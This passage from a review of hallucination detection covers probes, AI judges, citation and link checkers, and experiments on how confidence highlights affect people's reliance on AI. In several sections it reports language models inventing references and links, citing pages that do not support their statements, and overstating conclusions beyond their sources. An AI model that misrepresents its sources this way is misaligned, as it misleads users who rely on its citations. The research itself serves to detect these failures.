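| Adapted semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe plus small trainable additions to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

Even a probe with an AUC of 0.90 can raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an answer contains 100 names and dates, five of them false. At the rates in the last row, the probe would catch three or four of the false ones but also flag nine or ten of the 95 true ones, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for practical use.

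The probes also target invented details more than false links between real ones. "Marie Curie discovered penicillin" links a real person to a real drug, so it has no fabricated name to flag. Probes also don't always beat simpler signals. Suresh and colleagues compared several kinds of probe on five models. On the standard answers of Llama-3.1-8B, the newest of the five, no probe exceeded the AUC of 0.70 achieved by an entropy score calculated from the output probabilities.

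### SpanUQ and errors the model repeats

SpanUQ, built by Zhang and colleagues at Amazon and Northeastern University, is a larger probe that finds the spans in an answer and scores each one. It learns to predict how much repeated answers would disagree, so the user gets much of the benefit of sampling without the extra computation.

To create the training labels, the researchers had a model write one main answer and 20 random ones to each prompt. An AI judge then checked whether each random answer supported, contradicted or didn't mention each claim in the main one. Each claim's label is the number of answers that contradicted it divided by the number that either supported or contradicted it. If six answers support a date, nine contradict it and five don't mention it, the label is 9/15, or 0.6.

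SpanUQ's AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.94 on five open models. On Qwen3-14B it reached 0.94, compared with 0.81 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.59 for stated confidence. These figures make SpanUQ look somewhat better than it is, because they measure how well it predicts disagreement between samples, which it was trained to predict, rather than how well it predicts falsehood.

In a separate test, human annotators judged 18.6% of the spans to be wrong. After the researchers removed the 20% that SpanUQ scored as most uncertain, 10.5% of the remaining spans were wrong. Removing the same share by token entropy left 15.2% wrong, and removing it by stated confidence left 16.4% wrong. If the removed spans are treated as flagged errors, SpanUQ flagged about 55% of the wrong spans and about 12% of the correct ones.

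Since the labels come only from agreement, SpanUQ also misses errors that the model repeats consistently. Human judges found that 5.8% of the spans with the least disagreement were still wrong. Users would see these errors marked as reliable. The judges also found that 22.3% of the spans with high disagreement were correct.

Probes need access to hidden states, so they can't be applied directly to closed models. As a partial workaround, an outsider can feed a closed model's answer into an open model and apply a probe there. When Obeso and colleagues tested this approach with five open models, the AUC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model lacked the knowledge to recognise correct statements. This suggests the approach may work less well on the strongest closed models, which the researchers didn't test.

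In *Mycelium*, a review of research on hallucination detection, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that researchers should disclose this substitution because the signal no longer comes from the model that wrote the answer. The open model in effect becomes a second AI judge whose verdict comes from its internal numbers rather than from text it writes.

### A second AI as judge

A judge model usually writes out a label or score for each claim in the answer. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that a judge can catch subtle problems that simpler methods miss, but is itself prone to hallucinating.

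Two models often make the same mistakes, probably because they were trained on much of the same text. If many web pages give the wrong year for a treaty, both models may have learned it. Giving both models web search doesn't solve the problem if they find the same inaccurate page.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose each model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 questions. They will agree on about 820 answers, and 1.2% of those will be wrong. If they share half their errors, they will agree on 900 answers, and 5.6% of those will be wrong. The user sees the models agree in both cases, but the agreed answer is more than four times as likely to be wrong in the second.

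A judge can be weaker than the model that wrote the answer. Wang and Zhang describe research in which even a weaker model provided useful extra information, since it can disagree where the first model repeats itself. Letting several models discuss the answer may remove that advantage. In one method they tested, AI agents deliberate before settling on an answer and a confidence score. The minority could give way to the majority, which reinforced a wrong consensus. A tool that uses several judges should therefore collect their verdicts separately.

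### What works best with closed models

The tests by Wang and Zhang allow a direct comparison of methods that an extension could use. The figures below are average AUCs on three sets of open questions:

| Method | All four models | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words in one answer | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| One stated confidence score | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Confidence divided between possible answers | 0.77 | 0.82 |
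| Semantic entropy over five answers | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Divided confidence, combined over five answers | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Across all four models, the best results here came from combining stated confidence with repeated answers. For GPT-5-mini, however, a single well-designed request did better than semantic entropy and about as well as five such requests. This may be because a stronger model's remaining errors are more stable, so repeating the question reveals fewer of them. If so, agreement checks will become less useful as models improve. GPT-5-mini is older than the GPT-6 models, so the table is better evidence about the methods than about today's chatbots.

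Scores from different studies can't be compared directly to rank methods. Belikova and Rykov show how much a score depends on the scoring rule. They used cases in which one annotator had marked a shorter stretch of text as false than the other annotators had. The same marks scored 0.03 out of 1 under a rule that required identical boundaries, 0.61 under one that measured overlapping characters, and 1.00 under one that accepted any mark inside the longer stretch. SpanUQ's score of 0.94 therefore doesn't establish that it is better than the probe that scored 0.90 on different text with different labels.

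Wang and Zhang found that hybrid methods did best overall on open questions. One of the two strongest, DiNCo, corrects for a model that is confident in everything. Suppose the model gives the answer 1951 a confidence of 0.9 and, when asked about 1952, gives it 0.8. The two answers can't both be right, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.7, which gives 0.53. It then averages this with the share of repeated answers that match the original. If seven out of ten give 1951, the final score is about 0.61.

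But both halves of that score come from the answering model. If all ten answers give 1951 and the model assigns no confidence to 1952, the score rises to 0.95, which makes the wrong year look almost certain.

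## How do citation checkers work, and what do they miss?

A citation gives a tool something outside the answering model to check. A full check tests whether the source exists, whether the link works, and whether the source supports the statement. Many checkers test only one of these, so a green tick may mean less than the user assumes.

ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, rejected over 100 papers that it had accepted for 2026 after peer review, because they cited literature that doesn't exist. An automated system flagged suspicious citations, and human experts confirmed that the works did not exist. The organisers later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. *HalluCitation Matters*, an earlier 2026 study, counted 20 papers with invented references at ACL and two related conferences in 2024, and 275 in 2025.

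Invented sources are the easiest citation error to detect, and it is harder to catch a real source cited for something it doesn't contain. Suppose a chatbot writes "Most invented references come from a few papers that are full of them" and cites *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper is real and audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, but it found that invented references are spread thinly over many papers.

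| Test | What the tool does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Looks up the title and authors in databases | Pass |
| Link | Requests the web page | Pass |
| Support | Compares the sentence with the paper's text | Fail |

### Does the source exist?

*CheckIfExist*, a free web tool by Abbonato (2026), looks up references in three scholarly databases:

1. It searches Crossref, which covers more than 140 million works, and takes the top three results. If there are none, it tries Semantic Scholar.
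2. It compares the reference with each result and keeps the best match.
3. If that match scores below 70 out of 100, or details such as the authors differ, it searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex as well and compares the author lists.
4. It reports that the work exists if the match score is above 50, and adds a confidence score, a list of likely errors and a corrected reference.

To compare titles, the tool counts the single-character changes that would turn one into the other:

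similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title)

The titles "The genetics of sleep" and "The genetics of sheep" differ by one letter. Without spaces, each has 18 characters, so the titles are 94% similar (1 − 1/18), although the two papers would have little in common.

The tool also checks the cited authors. If the titles are more than 80% alike but fewer than 90% of the authors match, it subtracts half the percentage of unmatched authors from the title score. A perfect title match with half the authors right would score 100 − 0.5 × (100 − 50) = 75. The tool then subtracts 10 to 20 points for each further problem, such as a name that appears in no database.

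Comparing authors matters because invented references often combine parts of real ones. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found a citation of the real paper Self-Refine with the correct identifier but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A tool that checked only the identifier would have accepted it. Even İlter's automated author comparison flagged only two of the nine references of this kind.

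Abbonato reports no accuracy test, but *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* reports results for CheckIfExist and four similar tools. The problematic references in that test included works that could not be found and real works cited with the wrong authors or identifiers.

| Tool | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
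| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

HalRef did no better than chance here, because a tool that flagged references at random would also have equal detection and false alarm rates. It is built for papers in one layout, which may have worsened its results.

Such false alarm rates are a serious problem where invented references are rare. To estimate how rare they are, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references whose titles matched nothing in the databases, then subtracted the share from before chatbots became common, which reflects ordinary problems such as garbled titles. By August 2025, the remainder was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site for social science and law. If the trend held until December, the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references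 in 2025.

Among 1,000 references from arXiv, about four would be invented. At the rates in the table, CheckIfExist would probably catch all four but also flag nearly 480 real ones. The test covered only three documents, which may not be typical. But even a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 50 real references, compared with four invented ones.

A real reference can fail the existence test because it is obscure, because its details are incomplete, or because the software misread it. The first version of İlter's audit, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to a source. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter found that the software had dropped spaces and attached stray text to valid identifiers when it read references from PDF files. The corrected audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

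The corrected audit sent 326 doubtful references for manual review. Of these, 19 were real works missing from the databases, and another 79 were items such as blog posts, technical reports and theses. İlter also recorded failed searches as "not checked" instead of counting them as evidence against the reference. Any tool for ordinary users should make the same distinction, since a search can fail because a database is temporarily unavailable. The machine-learning conference ICLR also reported a significant false alarm rate after automatically screening its 2026 submissions, according to *HALLMARK* (2026).

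The databases are also becoming less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite the listed work. Their method accepts a title if several papers cite it, so an invented reference will eventually pass if enough authors copy it.

### Does the link work?

A link checker requests the page much as a browser would. If the request fails, the checker can look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy suggests that the page existed but has since disappeared. If there is no copy, the AI may have made up the address.

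*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) applied this method to ten systems. Two were deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports.

| System | Links that failed | Failed, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
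| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

For the four GPT models, every failed link lacked an archived copy, which suggests that these models generated some addresses instead of copying them from search results. The sample for each GPT model was small, at 296 to 402 links, and newer models have replaced all ten systems. Rao and colleagues count every link in the last column as hallucinated, but some may be real pages that the archive never saved, so the label is uncertain for any single link.

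The share of links that fail varies by subject as well as by model. In a second test, which used questions from experts in 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed in healthcare and medicine, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

References that models write on request are much less reliable than these links. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, *GhostCite* (2026) collected 375,440 such references from 13 models, and 14% to 95% were invented, depending on the model. The study treats these rates as a controlled baseline, because people usually ask for sources to support a particular point, not for a fixed number of references on a topic.

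Rao and colleagues also released *urlhealth*, a small program that labels each link as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. They let three models use it to check and replace their links while answering 435 questions. The share of failing links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse in an early trial because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

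These results show more about what a developer could achieve than about what an external annotator could. The answering models corrected themselves before they gave a final answer, whereas a browser extension could only mark the bad links. The experiment measured only whether the new links worked. A model that swaps a dead link for a live page on the same topic improves its score even if the page doesn't support the statement.

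Between 10% and 20% of the links remained unknown, often because a site blocked the program or required payment. The researchers opened 600 unknown links from their earlier test in an automated browser, and 89% led to working sites, although most of these sites blocked access to the page. A checker that treated unknown links as bad would therefore usually be wrong.

### Does the source support the statement?

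To judge whether a source supports an answer, software has to compare their meanings. It first needs to split the answer into claims that it can test separately. The instructions for a checker in *Dr.Credit* (2026) use the example of a company that "launched in 2024 and raised $10 million". A source that mentions only the launch supports the first claim but not the second.

*SemanticCite*, an open-source tool by Haan (2025), shows how the rest of the procedure can work:

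1. A language model rewrites the cited sentence as a bare claim, without author names or reference numbers.
2. The software cuts the source into overlapping pieces of about 500 characters.
3. It picks 15 pieces that are close to the claim in meaning and 15 that share its key words. A ranking model then keeps the best three.
4. A language model compares the claim with those three passages and gives a verdict, a confidence score, an explanation and the passages themselves.

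There are four possible verdicts, which Haan illustrates with these examples:

| Verdict | Claim | What the source reports |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes | The same figure |
| Partially supported | Exercise guarantees a 50% cut in the risk of heart disease | Up to 50% in some studies, with varying results |
| Unsupported | Drinking coffee cures cancer | Some compounds may lower the risk of certain cancers, but the evidence is inconclusive |
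| Uncertain | Vitamin D supplements prevent all osteoporosis | The effect varies with age, dose and initial vitamin levels |

The last claim could also count as unsupported, since a varying effect contradicts "all". If the examples meant to define the categories are this hard to classify, borderline verdicts are likely to be unreliable.

In the example about invented references, the search would probably find the right passage in Zhao and colleagues' paper. According to that passage, the share of arXiv papers in which up to 10% of references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by only 0.1 points. The judge then has to detect that these numbers contradict the claim, which comparing the wording alone would miss.

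SemanticCite gave the expected verdict for 66% of the 112 test citations. Its best-known result, a weighted accuracy of 84%, is higher because it includes partial credit for near misses. The weighted score places verdicts on a scale from supported (3) to uncertain (0). An error of one step earns two-thirds of a point, so a tool that was always one step off would score 67%. When a citation is in fact supported, the scale also penalises a verdict of "uncertain" more than one of "unsupported".

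GPT-4.1 generated the expected verdicts used to train and test the smaller models, so the score measures how well they imitate GPT-4.1. Haan acknowledges that future work should compare the verdicts with those of human experts.

The tool in *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scored 68.1% on the CiteME benchmark, against 69.2% for people. CiteME consists of 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one citation removed, and the task is to find the missing paper. The score measures skill at finding a source, not at judging whether a given source supports a claim.

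A checker could still use CiteGuard by flagging a citation whenever the search leads to a different paper. But several papers may support the same sentence. When the researchers also counted alternatives that human experts considered suitable, the GPT-4o version's score rose from 45% to 63%. The tool may also work less well outside computer science. The Kimi K2 version found 60% of the missing papers on CiteME but only 28% in a set of 20 biomedical excerpts.

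A larger study suggests that citations fail most often because the cited page doesn't support the statement. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that wrote reports with web search. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the statements, depending on the model. Some of these failures may come from the method, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, when the citation may have been intended only for the last sentence.

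When the models searched more, their sources supported a smaller share of their statements. After the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. A long report with many working links can therefore look better researched than a short one but represent its sources less accurately.

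### What the checks miss

A checker can only compare a claim with text it can access. When a paper is behind a paywall, SemanticCite uses the abstract, the short summary that is usually free. Haan considers this the main obstacle to higher accuracy, because abstracts often leave out the conditions and exceptions that determine whether a claim is fair. In a test by Choi and colleagues, GPT-4o recognised only 17% of correct citations when given the abstract and 36% when given the full text. Newer models may do better, but they would still need access to the full text.

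A tool that offers only "yes" or "no" can easily miss partial support. Rao and colleagues' paper, for example, gives SemanticCite's accuracy as 84% without mentioning that the figure is weighted. The source exists, the link works and the number is there, so a yes-or-no checker would probably pass the sentence. Checkers can also underrate the support for a sentence with several references. SemanticCite judges each source separately, so if two papers each support half of a claim, it may label both "partially supported" even though together they cover the whole claim.

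Selective citation is even harder to detect, because every citation may be accurate. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for conclusions stronger than the cited documents justify. One AI agent gathered passages that support each conclusion, another looked for passages that limit or contradict it, and a judge model scored the mismatch from 1 to 5. One report concluded that a newer image-generation method was more promising than systems based on Stable Diffusion. In a paper it cited, the newer method won in human ratings but lost on a benchmark.

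Depending on the set of questions, 25% to 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially too strong, compared with 45% to 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. These percentages depend on how strict the judge is, and an agent told to find objections will usually find some. The method also covers only the documents that the report cites. If an answer cites one favourable study and leaves out five unfavourable ones, the method will not detect the omission.

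None of the three tests checks whether the source is reliable, so a weak source can get a green mark even if nobody planted it to mislead. A retracted paper may still be in the databases, its link may still work, and its text may still contain the discredited finding. A checker would need to consult a list of retractions to detect the retraction. *Dr.Credit* instructs its judge to ignore the source's authority. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark tests the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability.

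Citation checkers also have little to check when a statement has no citation, and many such statements are true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots make some claims that are supported by pages they retrieved but didn't cite. For ChatGPT, these claims scored 3.33 on the study's factuality scale, close to the 3.47 for claims supported by their own citation. Flagging every uncited sentence would therefore raise many false alarms, but skipping them would leave part of the answer unchecked. To avoid both problems, a checker would have to search for evidence itself, as the source-comparing extensions try to do.

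## Do confidence scores and highlights improve people's decisions?

Confidence scores and highlights often change how much people rely on AI answers, but experiments have rarely found that they improve people's decisions. A warning can lead a reader to reject a true statement as easily as a false one, so experiments need to measure how often readers reject each.

### Three measures of reliance

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had people answer each question twice, first alone and then after seeing an AI's advice. They counted only the cases where the advice differed from the first answer, because someone who already agreed with the AI has no choice to make. Each of these cases has one of four outcomes:

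| | The person takes the advice | The person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The advice would improve the answer | Good advice followed | Underreliance |
| The advice would not improve the answer | Overreliance | Bad advice resisted |

Three measures follow from these counts:

- **Following good advice:** the share of good advice that people take, which Bo and colleagues call relative LLM reliance.
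- **Resisting bad advice:** the share of bad advice that people reject, which they call relative self-reliance.
- **Appropriate reliance ratio:** the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice.

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, so they can't tell them apart.

Suppose people receive 100 pieces of good advice and 100 pieces of bad advice from an AI, and follow 60 of the good and 40 of the bad, a ratio of 1.5. After a tool adds warnings, they follow 45 of the good and 30 of the bad, which is still a ratio of 1.5. They avoid 10 mistakes but reject 15 more pieces of good advice. They rely on the AI less, but are no better at telling good advice from bad.

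The cost of this extra caution depends on *g*, the share of the advice that is good:

share of right choices = *g* × rate of following good advice + (1 − *g*) × rate of resisting bad advice

If half of the advice is good, the warnings lower the share of right choices from 60% to 57.5%. If 90% is good, the share falls from 60% to 47.5%. In both cases, the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice is 1.5. This ratio can look good even when people ignore nearly all advice, since following 2% of good advice and 1% of bad advice gives a ratio of 2. Researchers therefore need to report the two rates as well.

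### Disclaimers compared with highlights

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 people in the United States through a crowdworking site and analysed the answers of 397. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They could earn a small bonus for accuracy. GPT-4o generated the advice, and the researchers made sure that half of it was wrong on the logic questions. Each person saw one of four versions:

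- **Control:** a recommended answer with an explanation.
- **Disclaimer:** the same text, followed by a fixed reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem.
- **Highlighting:** the same text, with tokens in pink if their probability was below about 0.61 and in red if it was below about 0.37.
- **Implicit answer:** the reasoning without the conclusion, which people had to work out themselves.

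These are the results for the logic questions:

| Version | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer produced a statistically significant improvement in the ratio, one that chance alone would rarely produce. Highlighting and the implicit answer made people significantly better at resisting bad advice, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice. With highlighting, the share of good advice they followed fell from 66% to 52%, though this could be due to chance. If the drop is real, highlighting would lead to fewer right choices where most advice is good. With 90% good advice, the formula above gives 64% right choices for the control, 53% for highlighting and about 70% for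 the disclaimer.

The disclaimer's success is surprising because the same sentence appeared under both right and wrong advice, so it couldn't show people which advice to reject. It probably worked by making them read the argument more critically. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt habitual reliance. That would help most with a logic question, where readers have everything they need to spot the mistake.

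The evidence for the disclaimer is also weak. The researchers compared the ratio with the control's 12 times across the two tasks, and only this comparison was significant (p = 0.04). About one comparison in 20 would be significant by chance. They didn't test the disclaimer directly against highlighting, so the gap between 1.62 and 1.35 may be noise. The share of correct final answers didn't differ significantly between any version and the control. Overall, people got 36% of answers right before the advice and 46% after it. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, they would have reached 62%.

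The jar task needs a different definition of following advice, because people can move part of the way towards a number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a weight of 0.5. Bo and colleagues calculated the ratio with three thresholds for what counts as following:

| Version | Any real move towards the advice (above 0.01) | More than halfway (above 0.5) | Almost all the way (above 0.99) |
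|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.07 | 1.32 | 1.45 |
| Disclaimer | 1.17 | 1.38 | 1.91 |
| Highlighting | 1.20 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| Implicit answer | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

None of these ratios, including 1.91, differs significantly from the control group's. The underlying rates show that people were more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. With highlighting, they adopted good advice almost completely in 30% of cases, compared with 47% in the control group. With the implicit answer, they resisted bad advice more often (43% compared with 15%, counting any real move towards the advice as following it), but they also moved towards good advice less often (67% compared with 91%). Some may have skipped the calculation.

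People who saw the highlights also took longer over the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. On the logic questions, their confidence in their answers rose more when they were wrong to follow or reject the AI than when they were right to do so.

The disclaimer might stop working with longer use. People in the experiment saw it only four times, in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a constant warning. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) makes a similar point about AI products, which often attach the same disclaimer to many kinds of answer. An external tool that only added another permanent reminder would probably help little.

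### Marks on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed marks help. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. The participants had no medical jobs, and nearly all had a degree. They could open links in the answer or search the web before they decided. One group saw plain answers, and the other three saw different displays of uncertainty:

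- one score for the whole answer, which the model stated itself
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score
- a red background behind individual words, darker where the token probability was lower

| Display | Agreed with the AI overall | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
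| Whole-answer score | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Marking words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the two effects cancelled out. These rates aren't directly comparable with the reliance measures above, because people didn't first answer without the AI, and some who agreed with it might have given the same answer anyway.

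Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on words reassure people. One possible reason is that a few red words make the rest of the answer look safe. Zhang and colleagues, who built the SpanUQ probe, warn that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text.

The marks on reasoning steps didn't change agreement, but people who saw them looked elsewhere for information less often. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute.

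No display significantly improved accuracy. The study could have missed a modest gain, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect roughly a doubling of the odds, which for accuracy would mean a rise from 66% to about 79%. But all three groups with marks scored slightly lower than the group without them, so there is no sign of a missed gain.

The quality of the marks may partly explain this result. The researchers wanted to reflect what current models produce, so they didn't select or adjust the answers to make the scores better calibrated. Some participants noticed that the AI's stated certainty didn't match the quality of its answers. The questions were also hard to check. One person reported verifying answers carefully through web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

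### Colours that helped people catch an error

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger benefit. In its first experiment, run at Microsoft Research, 90 people chose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Those with an AI search tool took about half as long as those with an ordinary search engine. But when the comparison involved a car whose cargo space the AI often got wrong, 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search-engine group. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

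The second experiment tested whether colour-coding numbers could reduce this overreliance. The 120 participants used an AI search tool to make three comparisons, and the AI was likely to get the third one wrong. One group saw plain text. Another saw numbers in red if their token probability was 50% or less and in green if it was higher. A third group saw only the red marks.

| Display | Correct on the third comparison |
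|---|---|
| No colours | 26% |
| Red and green | 58% |
| Red only | 53% |

Accuracy on the first two comparisons was high in every group. The colours helped on the third, where the AI was wrong, because they prompted people to ask again. Among people who saw colours and began by asking the AI for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second task, when the AI was right, and 15 of 31 did on the third. Without colours, only 2 of 19 asked such a question on either task.

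The experiment made it unusually easy to act on a warning. The researchers gave the AI the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task. The early answers were therefore mostly correct and marked green, while the first answer in the third task was often wrong and marked red. Asking again produced the correct figures. The result shows that many people respond to an accurate warning when checking is quick and works, but not how they would respond to a tool that often marks correct numbers red. Even in these favourable conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

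### Displays that people prefer

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) also reports favourable results, but the study measured opinions instead of decisions. The researchers showed 208 IBM employees AI answers containing errors, next to a source the employees were to assume was correct. The employees first rated an unmarked answer and then six ways of showing how well it matched the source. The displays coloured everything, coloured only the doubtful parts, or added numerical scores, and each came in one version for phrases and one for single words.

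In both experiments, people liked coloured phrases best when the whole answer was coloured. This display also raised their trust in the AI, from 2.6 to 3.3 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second. The results on whether it made answers easier to check were less consistent:

| Display | Ease of checking, experiment 1 | Ease of checking, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 4.29 | 4.81 |
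| All phrases coloured | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| All words coloured | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| Numerical scores on words | 4.32 | 3.57 |

Colouring all phrases significantly improved results only in the first experiment. Colouring all words helped in the first experiment but made checking significantly harder in the second, where the answers had more marks. People always saw the unmarked answer first, so they already knew the text when they rated the coloured versions, which could have made those versions seem easier to check.

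Higher trust isn't necessarily good when the answer contains errors. Do and colleagues argue that the marks helped calibrate trust, because people who initially thought the answer was accurate lowered their trust, while the others raised theirs. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second initially thought it was accurate. People who start with unusually high ratings also tend to give more moderate ones later, whatever they see in between.

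The marks were much better than a real tool's. In the first experiment, the researchers set the scores by hand. In the second, they edited errors into a correct answer and had software score how closely each part matched the original. A real tool doesn't have the correct answer to compare with.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in the quality of the marks, in how easily people could check a doubtful statement, and in what the researchers measured:

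| Experiment | Quality of the marks | How people could check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues, highlighting | Token probabilities, not tested for accuracy | By their own reasoning only | More caution, no significant gain in the ratio |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Uncalibrated | Links and web search, but hard questions | No significant gain in accuracy |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Arranged to coincide with errors | A second query | Large gain in accuracy on the task with the error |
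| Do and colleagues | Set by hand or from the correct answer | A reliable source beside the answer | Higher ratings, decisions not measured |

Signal quality probably explains much of the difference. In a long argument, highlights based on token probabilities may mark a harmless choice of words and miss a faulty step. In the car experiment, the software coloured only the measurements, so a low probability usually concerned the number the decision depended on.

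How much a warning helps depends partly on the task, because the user still has to find the right answer. Someone comparing cars could get the correct cargo space by asking again, but someone with a highlighted medical claim had to find a suitable page and understand it. Bo and colleagues asked their participants not to consult outside sources.

A small experiment shows that finding a doubtful statement and judging it correctly are separate problems. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people two long AI answers and required them to make five checks on each. In one answer, every sentence was labeled as having low, medium or high support. In the other, the system picked out specific doubtful points, ranked them, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check them.

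With U-Lens, people used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements without errors, compared with 1.75 with the plain labels, and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their verdicts on the checked statements were correct 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% with the plain labels, but the group was too small to be confident that accuracy improved. Both displays marked the text, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than unmarked text.

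The choice of outcome can also make the same display look good or bad. Highlighting in the experiment by Bo and colleagues would look successful if they had measured only resistance to bad advice, but unsuccessful if they had measured only helpfulness ratings. The word marks in the medical experiment would look helpful to a company that wanted people to agree with its AI. Preference ratings are especially weak evidence of better decisions. Most people in the early interviews for HILL saw no use in a general disclaimer, yet a disclaimer was the only display that improved the reliance ratio in the experiment by Bo and colleagues.

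### What follows for external tools

In these experiments, the researchers simulated the marks or built them into the system that showed the answer. None tested a browser extension or another tool that people had installed themselves. Three of the experiments used word highlights based on token probabilities, which an extension can't read from a chat page. Spatharioti and colleagues had to use GPT-3 because GPT-3.5, the newer model in their first experiment, didn't provide these probabilities.

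An extension would have to use another signal, such as a second AI or repeated answers, and people's response would depend on how good that signal was. Experiments with artificial signals can overstate how well people would respond. *Learning to Trust* (2026), which studies whether people can learn from experience to interpret an AI's confidence, used invented scores so informative that an ideal observer could tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. In Wang and Zhang's comparison for closed models, the best text-only method had an average AUC of 0.83. If its scores followed the same kind of distribution as the invented ones, an ideal observer would be right only about 75% of the time when half the answers were wrong, and real users would probably do worse.

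The experiments also exposed people to far more errors than they would meet on many everyday questions. The AI was wrong half the time in the medical experiment and on the logic questions, and the answers in the first IBM experiment were about half inaccurate. When errors are rarer, a general loss of trust leads users to reject more good advice. A display that only makes people more cautious could therefore have no net effect on decisions in an experiment but make them worse in everyday use.

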